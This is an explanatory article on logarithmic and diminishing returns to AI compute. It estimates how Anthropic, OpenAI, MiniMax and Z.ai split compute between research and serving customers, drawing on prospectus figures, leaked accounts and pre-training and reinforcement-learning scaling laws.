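# Returns to scale in frontier AI compute spending, and its division between research and deployment

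## What does it mean to say that returns to AI compute diminish?

Compute is the computing power AI developers use to build their models and run them for customers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. A chip testing ideas for the next model cannot answer customers' questions at the same time, so every developer has to divide its compute between research and serving customers. The right division depends on how much a developer gains from extra compute and how quickly that gain shrinks as spending rises.

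In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Patel asked why Anthropic would not put well over half its compute into research, given that Amodei expects genius-level AI within a few years. Amodei answered with what he called "log returns to scale". Once a company spends something like $50 billion a year on research, each further dollar adds so little that the company settles on a middling share, "not 5%, not 95%". He argued that moving compute from one use to another would change little, since going from 50 to 70 percent research multiplies research compute by only 1.4. Patel replied that "diminishing returns on a genius could be quite high", meaning that an additional genius may add less than the one before and still be worth a great deal.

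### The uses of compute

A final training run produces the model a developer releases. Before it starts, researchers run experiments at various scales (often called "derisking runs", according to Epoch AI), generate synthetic data (training material that other models write) and train models that the company never releases. Together these preparations cost far more than the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and 22.6 and 12.3 percent at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. These estimates have wide error bars. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the calculations performed than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while someone waits for a result or repairs a failed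 job.

Research compute also includes the compute used by a developer's own agents, which are AI systems that write code and run experiments for its staff. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat this compute as an input separate from experiments and training. They found no public figures for what companies spend on it, but they quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it cannot exceed 100 percent.

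The remaining compute is serving compute, which runs finished models for customers, whether or not they pay. The research share, *s*, is the fraction of a developer's compute that goes to research. This split differs slightly from Amodei's, which is between training and inference (running a trained model). Inference by a research agent, for example, counts as research here.

Companies can often use the same hardware for either research or deployment. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which describes the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026. The company does not disclose how it decides the split.

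### Marginal returns, logarithms and elasticities

The marginal return to an input is the amount one more unit of it adds to output while the other inputs stay the same. Returns diminish when that amount shrinks as the input grows. They are logarithmic when multiplying the input by a given factor always adds the same amount of output. In the invented example below, every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points of capability.

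| Compute (units) | Capability (points) | Units added since the row above | Gain per added unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | – |
| 10 | 20 | 9 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 30 | 90 | 0.111 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 900 | 0.0111 |

Capability rises by 10 points at each step, but each step takes ten times as many new units of compute as the last, so the gain per unit falls tenfold from row to row. The formula is capability = 10 + 10 log₁₀(compute), and the marginal return is about 4.3 divided by the compute already in use. If the budget doubles, the next unit adds half as much capability. Amodei's factor of 1.4 adds about 1.5 points on this curve, roughly a seventh of one step.

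Cunningham and colleagues define an elasticity as the percentage change in an output that follows a one-percent change in one input, with the others unchanged. If output grows as compute^*a*, the elasticity is *a* at every level of compute. With *a* at 0.5, ten times the compute gives 3.2 times the output, and the marginal return falls by a factor of 3.2, compared with a factor of ten on the logarithmic curve. Both curves show diminishing returns, but they have very different implications for large budgets because the elasticity on the logarithmic curve keeps shrinking, in the table from about 0.43 at one unit of compute to 0.11 at a thousand.

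Whether returns to compute diminish depends on how capability is measured, and capability has no natural unit. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, or standard tests. They report that the relation between capability and the logarithm of training compute has looked close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude, though they would like estimates that reach past 2024. For their own model, they define capability as *e* raised to the power of the ECI score, which makes the elasticity of capability with respect to training compute about 6.5, a steeply increasing return. The same tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points to the ECI score and multiplies capability, as their model defines it, by about three million.

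A company cannot decide how much to spend on compute from a logarithmic benchmark curve alone. It also needs to know how much benchmark points are worth in terms of something it wants. Suppose that every 10 points in the table doubled what customers would pay for the model's work. Capability would still be logarithmic in compute, but the model's value would double with every tenfold increase in compute, which is a power curve with an elasticity of about 0.3.

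### One input or all of them

In economics, "returns to scale" describes how output changes when all inputs rise together. If a firm doubles its staff, machines and materials and gets twice the output, its returns to scale are constant. Amodei used the phrase "log returns to scale" differently, to describe what happens when compute rises and the rest of the company stays more or less the same.

Returns to compute can diminish even when returns to scale are constant. If research effort depends equally on researchers and compute, with an elasticity of 0.5 for each, then doubling both doubles the effort, but doubling compute alone raises it by only 41 percent. The next addition of the same size raises it by less, because the same number of people must use more machines. Cunningham and colleagues also assume constant returns to scale for research effort, which they build up from human researchers,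 experimental compute and the compute that runs research agents. They treat this assumption as a convention, since effort has no natural unit and any tendency for discoveries to get harder appears at the next step, where effort turns into better algorithms.

The distinction matters in practice because a company that meets diminishing returns on one input can buy another. Amodei said that the money for extra research compute might do more good in serving customers or hiring better engineers. The distinction also makes past trends harder to interpret. Amodei's list of what drives progress in training starts with raw compute, followed by the quantity and quality of data, and these have risen together. He recalls that OpenAI's first GPT model learned from something like a billion words. Today's models learn from trillions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. A historical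 curve of capability against compute therefore includes some of the return to data.

### Scores, usefulness, revenue and social value

Much of the confusion about diminishing returns comes from what people count as output. Output may be a measurement of the model, such as its loss (its error in predicting text) or its score on a test. Amodei used this kind of evidence when he cited other developers' reports that results on mathematics contests rise linearly with the logarithm of training time. He said that Anthropic sees the same pattern across a wide variety of tasks in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Outsiders can check little of this because developers have published few such curves for reinforcement learning.

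A small rise in a model's scores can make it much more useful. Amodei described a big difference in productivity between a model that writes 90 percent of the lines of code and one that writes all of them, presumably because with the second a programmer no longer has to keep stepping in. Usefulness can also lag behind the scores. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broad ones that raise economic output, and in their model the narrow ones can advance rapidly while the broad ones barely improve. They cite a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

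Revenue depends on customers and competitors as well as on compute. Anthropic's revenue has lately grown much faster than its compute spending. Its revenue in April to June 2026 was 1,368 percent higher than a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure costs were 300 percent higher, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

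These figures are average returns, total revenue divided by total compute, and they reflect more than changes in compute. The models improved and demand surged in those months, while Anthropic was using capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months earlier. The figures therefore don't refute Amodei's description of the returns to training as logarithmic, but they do show that revenue per unit of compute can still rise steeply at his company. Competition can hold that revenue down. As Patel pointed out, a developer's margin depends on how good the alternative is, so a better model may earn its maker very little extra if a rival releases an equally good one the same month.

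The value to society is usually larger than the revenue. Cunningham and colleagues think developers' revenues are likely only a small share of the value they create. They cite choice experiments by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026), who asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots and estimated that the benefit to users was well above the companies' revenues. Amodei argued that if AI helps cure diseases, the AI company and the drug maker will divide some of the proceeds, and patients will receive an "enormous consumer surplus", a benefit beyond what they pay.

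A company's return can also exceed society's. When Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year would bring substantially more than $300 billion would, Patel said it would if a competitor were buying a trillion. A developer might gain a lot from keeping up, mostly by keeping customers, while the world might gain little.

I think Amodei and Patel disagreed less directly than it first seemed. Amodei's logarithm relates training compute to model quality, while Patel's claim is about the value of the work done by his "geniuses", which are copies of a finished model. To derive a middling research share from the logarithm, one has to know how revenue responds to model quality. Whether the value of the geniuses' work justifies a bigger compute order depends on how much of that value the developer would keep.

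### The size of the budget and its division

Deciding how much compute to buy is separate from deciding how to split it, and Amodei described the purchase as coming first. A developer reserves data centres a year or two ahead. When the capacity arrives, customer demand largely determines how much is left for research.

A company's total compute can change by a much larger factor than the share it spends on research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers, so if it had served no customers that year, its research compute would have roughly doubled. On the curve in the table, a doubling adds 3 points and a 17-fold increase adds 12.

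A company that raises research from 50 to 70 percent of a fixed amount of compute gets 40 percent more research compute but has 40 percent less for serving customers. Logarithmic returns shrink the benefit of the extra research compute, but they do not shrink this loss. A larger total budget avoids the tradeoff, and Amodei's main objection to one was the risk of bankruptcy if revenue arrives a year late. Amodei's point about logarithmic returns is a better argument for a middling research share than for a modest budget, because part of any larger budget would go to serving customers, and the revenue from that does not follow the training curve.

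## How do AI developers divide their compute today?

Anthropic put at least two thirds of its compute spending into research in the first half of 2026. OpenAI put in about half in 2025, down from nearly three quarters in 2024. These shares all fit Amodei's "not 5%, not 95%", but that range is very wide. Neither company publishes its split, so outsiders estimate it from share-sale documents, leaked accounts and press reports of what the companies told investors. Estimates of OpenAI's research share for 2025 vary by about 20 percentage points, depending on which lines of the accounts one counts as compute.

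### Anthropic

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November to add the third quarter. The company reports a single total for compute and infrastructure, which rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Its cost of revenue, the direct cost of what it sells, rose from $1.02 billion to $2.38 billion between the same two periods. This is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers.

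Tom's Hardware estimated the split from these two lines. It put the cost of free access to Claude at no more than $119 million in early 2025 and $640 million a year later. Subtracting the cost of serving paying and free users from the total leaves the cost of training, research and the company's own use of Claude. This was at least $1.20 billion, or 52 percent of compute spending, in early 2025 and at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, a year later. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 44 percent in the first period and 27 percent in the second. Including free users, the share was a little under half and then about a third.

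The research share probably rose, although these figures are limits and a rising lower limit does not prove it by itself. If the share had already been 66 percent in early 2025, serving would have cost about $0.8 billion then. Nearly a third of the $1.14 billion attributed to serving would have to be something other than compute, with no such error in the 2026 figure, which is unlikely. Research compute grew almost fivefold in a year, while spending on paying customers grew 2.3-fold.

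Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter (July to September), according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). That is more than it spent in the whole first half. About $5.0 billion of compute in that quarter came under short-term commitments, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Anthropic told investors that such compute costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts.

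Anthropic's nine-month total reached $18.8 billion, over half of operating expenses, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The company spent $7.3 billion in all of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal figure that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Tom's Hardware's estimate of the split ends in June, before this jump. The third-quarter figures are unaudited, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has the standard warning that the information "is not complete and may be changed".

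### OpenAI

The 2024 figures for OpenAI come from documents that the company gave investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw. They listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it doubled the $1 billion to estimate what OpenAI incurred in 2024. It could not tell how OpenAI distinguished training from research, so it added the two together. This gives about $5 billion for research, including training, and $1.8 billion for serving, a research share of 74 percent.

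The guess about amortisation has a modest effect on the research share, which would be 77 percent with a three-year spread and 69 percent with no adjustment. A larger worry is that the documents included a forecast for the last quarter of the year. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites a later report that put inference and hosting in 2024 at $2.4 billion, which would lower the research share to 68 percent.

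Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to final training runs of released models. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's largest model, was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Using values near the middle of these ranges, 70,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $400 million, so this model probably accounts for most of the $500 million. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations in training and converted it into dollars.

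The journalist Ed Zitron obtained leaked OpenAI accounts for 2025, which the Financial Times verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI's research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, and its cost of revenue rose from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion, as Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. If all the research and development spending were research compute and all the cost of revenue were serving compute, research would have taken 72 percent of the total in 2025, slightly less than the year before.

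OpenAI's research spending is not all compute. It includes salaries and stock for researchers, and OpenAI granted its employees $6 billion of stock in 2025. The $10.59 billion of research spending that went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, is a better guide to research compute. It is still rough, since some of it may have paid for other things and OpenAI also rents compute from other companies.

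OpenAI's cost of revenue leaves out much of what it spends on running its models for users. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $8.8 billion on running its models in 2025, and they cite a report that about $4.5 billion of this went to paying users and most of the rest to free ones. They think OpenAI records the free users' compute under sales and marketing, because that expense jumped to $2 billion in the first half of 2025, while an earlier report put it at only $300 million for all of 2024. The leaked accounts are consistent with this explanation, since they show sales and marketing of $5.73 billion for 2025, enough to include some $4 billion of free ChatGPT use.

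OpenAI's leaked cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, but serving paying users accounts for only $4.5 billion of that. Microsoft's cut of OpenAI's revenue probably explains most of the difference. It is reportedly 20 percent, or about $2.6 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, which would bring the total to $7.1 billion.

OpenAI's serving compute cost roughly $8.8 billion in 2025, and its research compute cost between $8 billion and $11 billion. The lower end comes from Epoch AI's figure of $50 billion for total compute spending in 2026, which implies about a third as much, or $17 billion, for 2025. The upper end comes from OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. Either way, research made up about half of the total, in line with Epoch AI's estimate.

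OpenAI plans to shift back towards research. It expects to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, with nearly $440 billion (66 percent) going to training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026), which draws on internal documents obtained by The Information. OpenAI forecasts training spending of $32 billion in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure is 64 percent of the $50 billion that Epoch AI gives for all compute that year.

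I would not rely heavily on the later years of this plan. By early 2026, OpenAI expected to burn $25 billion of cash that year, up from the roughly $8 billion it had forecast a year earlier. It is also unclear whether "training" in the new forecast includes the research compute that OpenAI listed separately in 2024.

### MiniMax, Z.ai and the other large laboratories

The two Chinese companies disclosed their research compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Denain and Wu divided this spending into final training runs and all other research, so they give no split between research and serving. They matched each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later, because a developer pays for a model's research months before launch. They then estimated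 the cost of each final run from the number of operations it used, with ranges for chip rental prices and for how fully the chips were used.

Final runs took about twice as large a share of research compute at MiniMax as at OpenAI or Z.ai, but much of the difference comes from one family of video models, Hailuo. Excluding Hailuo's final runs lowers MiniMax's share from 22.6 to 12.2 percent. The 12.2 percent figure is too low because the total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. Z.ai's figure is incomplete because it covers fees to outside suppliers but not the cost of hardware that Z.ai owns.

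Denain and Wu had a reason to expect a higher share at both companies, because a developer behind the frontier can learn from its rivals which ideas work and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Final runs are a minority of research compute at all three, so a developer that moves compute from customers to research will probably use much of it for more experiments and training data rather than one larger training run.

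Epoch AI estimates the other big developers' computing capacity, but not how they divide it between research and deployment. Its median estimates for December 2025 are the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The DeepMind figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, partly because outsiders do not know how much of Google's hardware goes to its laboratory and how much to cloud customers and other products.

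The table below sets out the splits in billions of dollars. Serving includes free users.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Serving compute | Research share | Final runs as share of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least 1.20 | at most 1.14 | at least 52% | – |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 5.93 | at most 3.02 | at least 66% | – |
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 5 | about 1.8 | about 74% | 9.6% |
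| OpenAI, 2025 | about 8 to 11 | about 8.8 | about half | – |
| OpenAI, plan through 2030 | nearly 440 | about 225 | about 66% | – |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | 0.141 | – | – | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | 0.216 | – | – | 12.3% |

### What blurs the comparison

Free users account for most of the apparent difference in how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their compute. Serving paying customers took roughly a quarter of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and at most 27 percent of Anthropic's in early 2026. But OpenAI spent nearly as much again on free users, who made up at most a fifth of serving costs at Anthropic.

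Free users may have accounted for much less than a fifth of Anthropic's serving costs. Anthropic's gross margin for 2024, the part of revenue left after serving costs, was minus 94 percent counting only paying users and minus 109 percent including free users, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025). For each dollar of revenue, the company therefore spent $1.94 on serving paying users and 15 cents on serving free ones, or about 7 percent of the serving total. A comparison that counts free use as marketing will make OpenAI look far more focused on research than it is, but will change Anthropic's figures only a little.

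Serving by cloud partners is harder to correct for. Microsoft licenses OpenAI's models and runs them for its own products, such as the Copilot assistant, and the 2024 estimate presumably leaves out that compute. Epoch AI thinks the amount is significant but smaller than what OpenAI uses for its own serving. If Microsoft had used half as much compute as OpenAI to serve the models, research would have made up 65 percent of all compute devoted to OpenAI's models in 2024, instead of 74 percent.

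Anthropic also sells through Amazon's and Google's cloud marketplaces, which handled 47 percent of its sales in 2025 and kept about $351 million in fees, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic records these fees under sales, marketing and partnerships. Even if all of them had paid for running Claude, they would equal less than 5 percent of its 2025 compute bill.

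Internal use has the opposite effect, making research's share look larger than it is. Anthropic's research and development line includes any use of Claude by its own staff, and Tom's Hardware's estimate counts all of that use as research. This includes work that is research, such as an agent writing training code, and work that isn't, such as a company lawyer asking Claude to check a contract. Outsiders can't tell how large the non-research use is, though developers' internal use of AI is growing quickly.

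All of these shares are also shares of spending. A company that buys short-term capacity at a high price to get through a busy month spends more per chip than it does under a five-year contract, so its division of chips can differ from its division of dollars. Anthropic pools its hardware, so one cannot simply assign the expensive chips to customers and the cheap ones to research.

### Does customer demand set the split?

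The share of Anthropic's compute that went to research rose between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, even though its revenue grew 14-fold. In Amodei's account, customer demand largely determines how much compute is left for research, so a surge in demand should have reduced that share.

Part of the explanation is that revenue is a poor measure of how much compute customers use. In early 2025 Anthropic earned $1.14 for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers. A year later it earned $6.84. Its sales rose by $15 billion, while its spending on serving paying customers rose by only about $1.4 billion. Total compute spending rose by $6.6 billion, so most of the increase was available for research.

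Anthropic's managers set the split between research and customers by deciding how much customer demand to leave unmet. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", yet it had at least two thirds of its compute in research, on hardware that it treats as one shared pool. This conflicts with Amodei's account, in which customers would have taken what they needed and research would have received an unexpectedly large remainder.

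Its third-quarter purchases support the same conclusion. The company bought billions of dollars of expensive short-term compute when it could, in principle, have moved chips from research to serving customers. Paying the higher price would make sense only if the research on those chips was worth at least as much. This inference is limited because some chips may suit one kind of work better than another, and a company may be reluctant to interrupt a long training run. We also don't know how the research share of its compute changed that quarter.

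OpenAI's experience in 2025 fits Amodei's account much better. The Decoder reports that the company's revenue grew 3.5-fold, the cost of running its models quadrupled, and it had to buy expensive capacity at short notice because demand exceeded its expectations. The research share of its compute fell from nearly three quarters to about half. Demand slowed the growth of research compute, but spending on it still rose from about $5 billion to at least $8 billion.

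The two companies differed in how much compute each dollar of sales required. OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40 to 33 percent in 2025, so its serving costs grew faster than its sales. At Anthropic, the share of revenue left after serving paying customers rose from 12 to 85 percent. A developer whose serving costs fall that fast relative to its sales can raise its research share during a boom, which OpenAI could not do. Amodei's account describes the pressure on a company well but leaves out how much room managers have to resist it.

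### Revenue per dollar of compute

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in mid-2026, then stopped rising in the third quarter of 2026. The table below shows the quarters in between, calculated from the company's totals and from growth rates reported by Hindustan Times and The Tribune. The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the least certain because it was calculated by subtracting the first nine months from rounded annual figures.

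| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.4 | 0.9 | $0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.8 | 1.4 | $0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.4 | 2.0 | $0.68 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.0 | 2.9 | $0.70 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | $1.39 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | $1.72 |

Most of the rise came in the two quarters between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026, when revenue grew almost sixfold while compute spending roughly doubled. The share of compute used for paying customers was falling, so the division of compute cannot explain this. Each dollar spent on serving customers must have brought in far more revenue.

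Greater efficiency is one possible explanation, because the same chips can serve more customers if a model needs fewer operations for the same task. But efficiency raises revenue per dollar of serving compute only to the extent that the company keeps the gain. Anthropic says that its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, cut the cost per task to customers by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, through a mixture of lower prices and better efficiency and "while preserving our margins". That release came too late to affect the second quarter, but it shows how the gain can go to customers instead. If Anthropic passes on the whole saving and keeps the same margin, each dollar of serving compute brings in the same revenue as before.

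Anthropic attributes the change to timing. It had bought its capacity well in advance, so its compute bill "did not fluctuate with in-period demand", and when demand surged, revenue rose while costs stayed largely fixed. Scarcity probably strengthened the effect, because a company with more customers than it can serve has little reason to cut prices or leave chips idle. Tom's Hardware suggests that the shortage also held serving costs down, since Anthropic could not spend money on chips it did not have. This explanation fits the speed of the change better than efficiency does, although nobody has published the data needed to separate the two.

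A temporary discount on compute also raised Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity came online, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026). If Anthropic had received the full capacity for free in both months, the discount would have saved it $2.5 billion. Adding that amount to its compute bill would reduce its revenue per dollar of compute from $2.08 to $1.43. The true effect must have been smaller, because the capacity was still arriving and the fee was presumably above zero. The discount may therefore explain much of the rise between the first and second quarters, but it cannot explain why the ratio was so far above its level of a year earlier.

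Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) presumes that costs rose faster than revenue in the third quarter because this discount ended. Lower selling prices played a smaller part. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Adding that back raises the third-quarter ratio only from $1.72 to $1.78.

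The expensive short-term compute could account for the whole decline. If short-term capacity carried a premium of roughly 50 percent, the $5.0 billion of compute would have cost about a third less without the premium, and revenue per dollar would have stayed at $2.08. Anthropic has not disclosed the actual premium. It had probably bought some short-term compute in the second quarter too. If so, the premium would have to exceed 50 percent to explain the decline by itself.

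Anthropic spent about $4.3 billion more on compute in the third quarter than in the second and took in $5.4 billion more revenue, or about $1.26 for each added dollar of compute. That is well below its second-quarter average of $2.08. The gap shows how much the revenue from the next dollar can differ from the average, although $1.26 is not the marginal return to compute, since some of the new capacity went to research that may bring in revenue later and some of the new revenue would have come anyway. Anthropic expects to use still more short-term compute in the near term, so revenue per dollar of compute could fall further even if its models keep improving.

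## How much capability does more compute buy?

With a developer's methods unchanged, using ten times the compute in the final training run has raised a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by about 9 points, with estimates ranging from about 7 to 15. The best score on the index has lately risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so a run ten times larger adds about as much as eight months of progress at the current pace. Developers can also spend compute on reinforcement learning after pre-training, or on each answer the finished model gives. Both approaches raised scores with little compute at first, but further gains now take much more.

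### Scaling laws for pre-training

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and a lower loss means better predictions. Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, the reducible loss, falls as a power of compute:

reducible loss = constant × compute^(−*a*)

Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated that a language model's loss falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. At that rate, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

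Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss and left out the unavoidable part. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula instead:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), *D* is the number of training tokens, and 1.69 is the floor. If a developer divides compute optimally between *N* and *D*, the reducible loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.15, so ten times the compute cuts it by about 30 percent.

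This is a smaller improvement than it looks next to 11 percent, because the reducible part is a small share of the total loss. For Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94, of which only 0.25 is reducible. A tenfold increase in compute would lower the total by 4 percent, to about 1.86.

The newer fit also changed how developers spend their compute. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Some of the weak returns in the earlier work therefore came from using too little data for the size of the model.

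### ECI points per tenfold increase in compute

A 4 percent fall in loss is a poor guide to what a model can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, relying on the many models that had been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. The ECI is a rescaled version of the paper's measure.

To separate compute from methods, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, which share a training recipe. They fitted the line

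capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is the return to compute and *b* reflects the quality of the methods. Three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models each, gave values of *k* between 0.12 and 0.20 and an average of 0.168.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. The two models are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one unit is worth roughly 24 ECI points. Ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units, which is about 9 ECI points.

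Cunningham and colleagues' figure of about 15 points comes from a regression across models with different recipes. Ho and colleagues warn that this approach overstates the return to compute, because the models with the most compute also tend to be newer and use better methods. When they pooled all their models in the same way, *k* rose to 0.22.

| Basis of the estimate | ECI points per tenfold compute |
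|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 family (Ho and colleagues) | 7 |
| Average of three Llama families (Ho and colleagues) | 9 |
| Llama 2 family (Ho and colleagues) | 11 |
| All models pooled (Ho and colleagues) | 12 |
| All models pooled (Cunningham and colleagues) | 15 |

The index has changed since that study, and its current scores suggest that 9 may be somewhat low. Epoch AI gives Llama 2-7B a score of 98.4 and Llama 2-70B a score of 113.6. Meta trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger model used about ten times the compute and scored 15 points higher. In the Llama 3.1 family, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 10 points, and going from 70 to 405 billion added only 3.5. The smaller gain could reflect weaker returns at larger scales, but it could also be noise, because the error ranges of the two larger models overlap.

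Increasing the final training run's compute by the factor of 1.4 from Amodei's example would improve the model by 1.3 points if a tenfold increase adds 9 points, or by 2.2 points if it adds 15. At the recent pace, that is five to eight weeks of progress.

The return looks larger when measured by the work a model can do on its own. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Ho and colleagues found that time horizon rises exponentially with their capability measure (R² of 0.85). With their value of *k*, this means that ten times the compute makes the time horizon about four times as long, an elasticity of roughly 0.6 that doesn't shrink as compute grows. Returns to compute can therefore be logarithmic on the ECI while time horizon follows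 a power law.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Until 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on everything that followed, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024 they learned to use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful answers, and it works best where a computer can check them, as in mathematics and programming.

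With these techniques, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, at a hundredth of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would need $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training. The estimate is rough because it rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

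The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by applying reinforcement learning to the base model of V3. R1 scores 139.7 on the ECI, 6.6 points more than V3's 133.1. If a tenfold increase in pre-training compute adds 9 points, the same gain from pre-training would have required about five times as much compute. DeepSeek put the computing cost of R1's additional training at $294,000, roughly a twentieth of the $5.6 million it reported for V3. Neither figure includes the cost of experiments. Part of the gain also comes from the longer reasoning that R1 does for each answer.

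Scaling reinforcement learning is this cheap only while it is a small part of total compute spending. Suppose pre-training uses 100 units of compute and post-training uses 1. A tenfold increase in post-training raises the total from 101 to 110, or 9 percent. The next tenfold increase raises it to 200, or 82 percent more, and the one after that raises it to 1,100. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, the first two increases would take eight months. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that post-training could not keep growing at the same rate for much more than a year.

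The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that the returns to reinforcement learning are themselves poor. His *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) uses charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised o1's score on a mathematics contest from about 33 to 66 percent. Ord estimated that it would take about a millionfold increase to match the benefit of a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute.

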